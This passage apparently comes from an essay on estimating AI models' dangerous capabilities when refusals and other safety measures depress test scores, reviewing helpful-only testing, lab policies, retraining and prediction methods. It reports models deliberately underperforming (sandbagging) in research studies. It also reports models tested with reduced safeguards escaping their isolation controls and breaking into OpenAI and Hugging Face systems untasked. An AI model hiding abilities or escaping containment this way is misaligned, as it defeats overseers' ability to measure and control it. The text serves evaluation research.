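But latent capability shouldn't include everything that training could produce. With enough data and computing power, an attacker could teach virology to a network that had never been trained on biology, and it would be odd to say that the network had the capability all along. It makes more sense to compare the treated model with one that never had the knowledge. Deeb and Roger point out that the number of retraining steps means little without such a baseline, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could provide one.

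Suppose an unlearned model and a filtered model of the same design both score 26%, and retraining on the same 100 documents raises the unlearned model to 60% and the filtered model to 34%. About 8 of the unlearned model's 34 points would then come from what the documents taught it, and the other 26 from knowledge it still had. An evaluator worried about theft should use the full 60%, because a thief could use the ability whatever its source. Only the 26 points are evidence that unlearning had hidden knowledge.

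## What can evaluators do instead of adding back an estimate?

An evaluator who can test a model without its mitigations doesn't need to correct its score. With less access, the alternatives are weaker. An evaluator who can retrain the model can try to train it not to refuse. One who can only send it questions has to choose questions the model will answer, or predict the missing score from other tests. If none of this works, the evaluator can still leave a safety margin when making decisions.

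### Testing the helpful-only model

The best option is to test a helpful-only model, because evaluators then don't have to assume how much safety training lowers scores, or whether the loss is a fixed amount or a percentage. However, such models still sometimes refuse or hold back.

The European Union includes this kind of test in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. The current wording is in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most advanced models and is available online from the Future of Life Institute. Developers who sign agree to give their evaluation teams, as appropriate, the model version with "the fewest safety mitigations implemented", such as a helpful-only model "if it exists". The teams should also get enough time (at least 20 business days for most tests) and enough engineering support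 to find refusals that artificially lower the scores.

Independent outside evaluators should get the same access before release, and some should get free access to the least restricted version afterwards. A developer can skip the outside tests before release if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none, or if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The second exception depends partly on the new model scoring no higher on tests of dangerous capability, and that comparison works only if refusals haven't lowered the new model's score.

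Some developers have no helpful-only version, and the words "if it exists" mean this clause doesn't oblige them to make one. But the Code also requires elicitation at least as good as a likely attacker could manage, and it lists further training among the methods. If attackers could train the refusals away, a developer would find it hard to justify testing the model with those refusals in place.

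Bowen and colleagues quote an earlier draft that would have required developers to compare a model's risk "with and without safety and security mitigations". In the final text, developers compare the risk with mitigations in place to the risk with the model "fully elicited". These comparisons should be much the same, since a model that still refuses isn't fully elicited, but the final wording leaves more room to argue about what counts as full elicitation.

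Company frameworks vary more. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI aims to test for dangerous capabilities with a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, even if this means making a separate version. OpenAI also states that its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology, "even without safeguards in place". These rules may change, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for cybersecurity.

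The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must include capability evaluation results and describe the mitigations, but the rules for these reports don't specify whether to run the evaluations with the mitigations off. In practice, Anthropic goes beyond these rules by using helpful-only versions of its models for some of its biology tests.

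### Which outsiders get access

In early 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that METR and the UK's AI Safety Institute had each tested four models with safeguards on. METR's were from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the institute's were unnamed. Developers' own tests weren't always clear either. Meta described some cybersecurity tests of its Llama models as "without guardrails", but the models kept refusing requests.

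Access has since improved for at least some groups. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with its biological filters off and GPT-5.6 Sol with neither filters nor learned refusals. In November 2026, four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) began working as assessors inside OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They assess the models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, which may not include dangerous-capability tests on a helpful-only model. Anthropic's policy also provides for outside reviewers, but it promises them an almost unredacted Risk Report rather than access to the model.

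The blog post *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* argues that outside evaluators should get at least a helpful-only model with no filters, and ideally the ability to train it further. This seems right, because evaluators who see only refusals can check that the safeguards work but have to trust the developer about what the model can do without them.

However, testing models with reduced safeguards creates security risks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the company ran cybersecurity tests on such models to measure their full ability. The models got around the controls that were supposed to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. A helpful-only model is also an attractive target for theft, and Bowen and colleagues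 accept that making one specially for testing adds a security risk. Both problems are good reasons to isolate these models more tightly, keep fewer copies, and not give them to every outsider who asks.

### Training the model on the task

An evaluator who has no helpful-only version may still be able to retrain the released model. This is easy if the weights are public, and sometimes possible if they are private. In early 2025, Bowen and colleagues noted that Google let customers train Gemini 1.5 further without restricting the training data. The evaluator trains the model on some examples of the task with good answers, then tests it on others. If the model was withholding an ability, a little training should bring it back.

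To test how well this works, researchers need a model whose true score they know, so they deliberately hide an ability that a model has. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a weaker model. Adding the password gives the true score, which the evaluator tries to reach without using the password.

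Training on a few good demonstrations often restored the hidden ability completely. Training on one kind of task could also restore abilities on others. Without demonstrations, reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for answers that a grader marks as correct) also often worked, but less reliably.

Reinforcement learning can fail if a model that is hiding its ability never gets an answer right, because the training then has nothing to reinforce. If the model still gets 2% of answers right, 1,000 attempts give about 20 successes to reward. Training on demonstrations avoids this problem, but somebody has to be able to write them, which may be impossible if the hidden ability is beyond any available expert.

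In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary password-locked models alongside models whose ability they had hidden with circuit breaking to make it harder to recover. On multiple-choice questions, better prompts alone recovered the true score of both kinds. On a programming task, only further training recovered it from the circuit-broken models. The researchers recommend training wherever the evaluator has the access to do it.

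In a later experiment, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed. A second team tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. Training on a single correct demonstration was enough to restore the underperforming models' full performance. But training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score afterwards didn't prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming.

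These results are encouraging for an evaluator who faces refusals, because a model that imitates a weaker one is harder to deal with. Its wrong answers look like ignorance, as they would under the invisible safeguard that Anthropic briefly used in Fable 5, while a refusal is visible. But in all of these experiments, the researchers themselves hid the abilities, over a short period of training. An ability that a large developer has spent months suppressing could be harder to recover.

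The other weakness is that training can teach the model new things, so some of the improvement may come from the examples, as with relearning after unlearning. An evaluator who wants the untreated score therefore has to keep the training short and use examples that don't give away the test answers.

### Giving every model the same training

Evaluators often want to compare models, and training the models first can make the comparison fairer even if it changes the scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proposed this for a different problem in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Developers increasingly train models on material that resembles popular tests, so a newer model may score higher just because it has had more of this training. The paper's remedy is to train every model on the same task-related data before testing it. Afterward, newer models largely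 lost their apparent advantage over older ones trained with the same amount of computing power.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) extended the idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. The models as released ranked quite differently from one benchmark to the next. After every model received the same training for each benchmark, the rankings agreed much better, and a single factor explained most of the differences in scores.

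Neither study was about safety training, but refusals also leave models unequally prepared for a test. Suppose model A scores 40% on a biology test, refusing many of the questions, and model B scores 55%. After both train on the same 1,000 practice questions, A scores 78% and B scores 70%. The evaluator can now say that A is probably more capable, even though it scored lower before the training.

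It would be a mistake to report 78% as A's untreated score, because the practice may have taught A something. It would also be a mistake to compare it with a danger threshold that a developer set for models without such practice. The same training won't remove every mitigation equally. A model would still score lower if its developer had filtered its training data or used an unlearning method that resists retraining. The evaluator would therefore be comparing what the models can do after a fixed amount of work by an attacker, which is arguably more useful than comparing untreated scores when anyone can download the weights.

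### Questions that don't trigger refusals

An evaluator who can't retrain a model can look for questions that require similar knowledge but sound harmless enough for the model to answer. Bowen and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, did this in the chemistry comparison of GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used about 400 multiple-choice questions from WMDP in place of testing the untreated models. Because the models almost never refused these questions, the scores give a lower bound on what the models know.

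To measure refusals separately, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, closer to what someone planning an attack might ask. They kept the 39 requests that Llama Guard classified as unsafe and used another automated grader to judge whether the models complied. Three of the models complied with 10–15% of the requests, or four to six each, while GPT-4o complied with about half. The sample is large enough to distinguish those three models from GPT-4o, but not from one another.

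With both results, an evaluator can decide without knowing how the model would have scored on the refused requests without its safety measures. Suppose the limit on the multiple-choice test is 60%. GPT-4o and o1 both exceed that, at 70–75%. Bowen and colleagues suggest that o1 might still be acceptable as an online service because it refuses reliably, provided that OpenAI guards the weights, while GPT-4o would need stronger safeguards first. If the limit were 80%, all four models might be acceptable.

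They also checked the stand-in on five of Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public. They trained a copy of each on 55 harmful requests with detailed answers, which removed most of the refusals, and ran both versions on the same tests.

| Llama model | Multiple-choice score, before and after | Refusals on open requests, before and after | Score on open requests, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
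| 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 22% → 23% | 74% → 8% | 15% → 5% |
| 3.2, 3 billion | 28% → 29% | 84% → 3% | 18% → 8% |
| 3.1, 8 billion | 54% → 52% | 80% → 8% | 18% → 15% |
| 3.1, 70 billion | 64% → 64% | 46% → 8% | 15% → 15% |
| 3.3, 70 billion | 66% → 66% | 64% → 21% | 15% → 23% |

Removing the refusals changed the multiple-choice scores by at most 2 points, so the refusals had not been lowering them. The two smallest models are weak evidence because they score about 25%, which is what guessing would give. The three larger models are good evidence that safety training can leave a model's multiple-choice score largely unchanged even when it makes the model refuse most open requests on the same subject.

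The results on the open requests show how noisy a measured mitigation effect can be. Subtracting the score before the retraining from the score after it gives an effect of −10 points for the two smallest models and +8 for Llama 3.3. One request is worth 2.6 points, so these effects come from three or four answers each, too few to conclude that the two smallest models knew more chemistry when they were refusing to discuss it. The grader also made mistakes. The three-billion-parameter model was recorded as getting 18% of the requests right and refusing 84%, which adds up to more than 100%. Bowen and colleagues put more trust in the multiple-choice results, and a correction estimated from the open scores would have been nearly meaningless.

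Stand-in questions are easier than the work they stand in for. Picking the right answer from four options doesn't require a model to plan a synthesis or work out why one failed. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out that models soon reach the top of public benchmarks, and that it is unclear what high scores mean for real biological risk. A low score on a good stand-in is therefore more informative than a high one, because a model that can't recognise the right answers probably can't carry out the work, but recognising them all doesn't show that it can.

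A model that gets 70% on a stand-in such as multiple-choice chemistry wouldn't necessarily get 70% on the open-ended questions it refuses if it answered them. To estimate the second score from the first, the evaluator needs to know how the two are related in models that answer both kinds of question.

### Predicting the score from other tests

Models that do well on tests of mathematics, programming and general science tend to do well on most other tests too. An evaluator who knows how scores on a hazardous test usually rise with scores on harmless ones can use a model's harmless scores to predict what it would have scored on the hazardous test without safety measures. Censored normal regression does something similar for patients on medication.

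In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) showed how regular the pattern is. They collected the benchmark scores of about 100 public models and found that a small number of underlying abilities accounted for most of the differences in scores. They could accurately predict from simpler tests how well models such as GPT-4 would do on agent tasks, which take many steps.

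*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reduces each model to a single number. Every model $m$ has an ability $C_m$, every benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $a_b$, and the expected score is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}.$$

This is again the log-odds model from educational testing. It puts benchmarks on one scale even if few models have been tested on all of them, because any two benchmarks with some models in common help to estimate each other's difficulty.

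To predict a suppressed score, the evaluator first estimates the model's ability from tests on which it doesn't refuse. Suppose this gives $C = 3.4$, and that the hazardous test has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1. Without refusals, the model should score about 80% on the hazardous test, regardless of what it scored while refusing. If models typically depart from the trend by 0.5 on the ability scale, the prediction ranges from 71% to 87%. A model that departs by twice as much could score as low as 60% or as high as 92%. If the prediction falls below the treated score, the evaluator can raise it to that score, assuming that safety training didn't improve the answers.

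Predicting a model's hazardous skill from its general ability fails if that skill doesn't follow the general trend. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about equally well on general knowledge tests in 2024, but Claude scored 15 to 20 points lower on the FAR.AI chemistry questions. A prediction from general ability would have missed that gap. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models are a more extreme case, because filtering lowered their biology scores but hardly changed their general ones. Their predicted biology score would be close to the unfiltered model's, well above their underlying capability.

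Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. If a developer trains a model heavily on biology for drug research, the model could be much better at virology than an evaluator would predict from its mathematics score. Evaluators worry most about models like this.

Learning the trend is also difficult. The models used to establish it have to answer the hazardous test freely, or the trend will include the effect of refusals. Apart from helpful-only versions, these are mostly older and smaller models, so the evaluator has to extend the trend to more capable ones. Yap and colleagues' predictions for treated people were too low for a similar reason.

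### Fitting a correction across many models

Prediction doesn't use the treated score, except at most as a lower limit. An evaluator with scores from many models could try to combine prediction with the treated scores, using a method similar to the one Chong and colleagues used to choose a medication correction. The evaluator would try many corrections on the treated models' scores, some fixed and some proportional, and keep the one that makes the scores on hazardous tests best fit the trend from harmless tests.

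Suppose models without safety training score 10 points lower on a hazardous test than on a general one, so models with general scores of 40%, 60% and 80% have hazardous scores of 30%, 50% and 70%. Two safety-trained models have general scores of 70% and 90%, and hazardous scores of 30% and 40%. On the same trend, their hazardous scores would be 60% and 80% without safety training. Adding 35 points to both gives 65% and 75%, each off by 5 points. Dividing both by 0.5 gives 60% and 80%, so the evaluator would keep the proportional correction. The evaluator could then correct the score of the next model from the same developer, even without a helpful-only version of it.

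Nobody appears to have published a correction of this kind for AI scores, so it is untested. It would probably be harder to get right than in genetic studies, which have thousands of treated people who take a few standard drugs. An evaluator might have only a dozen treated models, each with different safety training. With so few models, a flexible correction could fit the trend by accident.

The choice of safeguards could also confound the estimate. If a developer adds stronger refusals because its model is unusually good at biology, the fitted correction will raise the model's score only to the trend, although its true score is higher. In the example, if the second treated model's true score were 90%, the method would still give 80%. Evaluators could test the correction fairly by hiding the scores of some helpful-only models, estimating them with the correction, and comparing the estimates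 with the actual scores. Developers that keep both the helpful-only and safeguarded versions of their models could run this test now.

### Safety margins

Sometimes an evaluator has only a treated score and weak information about how much the mitigation lowered it. The refusal rate may still give bounds on the untreated score. If the upper bound is below the danger threshold, the evaluator doesn't need a more exact estimate. Otherwise, the evaluator can choose a margin and treat the model as dangerous if its treated score is within that margin of the threshold.

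A margin looks like a correction, because both involve adding a number to the score, but the numbers have different purposes. In the earlier example with three pairs of scores, the correction added the average loss of 12 points to the next model's 45% and gave 57%. That is the best single guess if the next model resembles the earlier ones, but it will be too low about half the time. A margin has to be large enough that the true loss rarely exceeds it. To be sufficient for 95% of such models, if their losses follow a bell curve, it has to be

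$$12 + 2.92 \times 8.2 \times \sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{3}} \;\approx\; 40 \text{ points}.$$

If the threshold is 80%, the corrected score of 57% is well below it. Adding the margin brings the total to 85%, so the evaluator applies the safeguards meant for a dangerous model. The evaluator has decided only that the evidence isn't good enough to rule out a score above 80%, not that the model would score 85% without safety training.

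Margins cause false alarms. If the model's untreated score really is 57%, the developer will restrict it unnecessarily. That may be acceptable when the alternative is releasing a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but it makes margins unsuitable for other purposes, such as ranking models or measuring progress. Adding 40 points to every treated model's score would overstate the capability of nearly all of them. A margin can also be too wide to be useful. If a model refuses every question, only a margin of 100 points is safe, so evaluators learn nothing about its capability from the test.

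The Code requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risk is acceptable, but it doesn't set the margin's size. The margin has to allow for tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, attackers who get around the mitigations, and improvements to the model after the test. A margin therefore makes sense even for a helpful-only score. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, would treat such a score as a lower bound because it comes from a one-time elicitation.

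Deciding how large to make the buffer is the hard part. Anthropic's first policy mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer", intended to leave room for a model to grow before it reached a dangerous level. According to an October 2024 review that Anthropic (2026) reproduces on its page about the policy's history, the company's methods couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Some of its tests had also left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

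The review rated the risk of substantial under-elicitation as low. A member of Anthropic's staff, commenting on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, said more precisely that the under-elicitation had been significant, but that the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. The company didn't know the models' full scores, but with that much margin it didn't need to. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model could likewise keep its existing safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

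This reasoning gets harder to use as models approach the thresholds, because the margin shrinks below the uncertainty. In August 2026, after internal tests of Astra and advice from experts, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, though it had not established that Astra had them.
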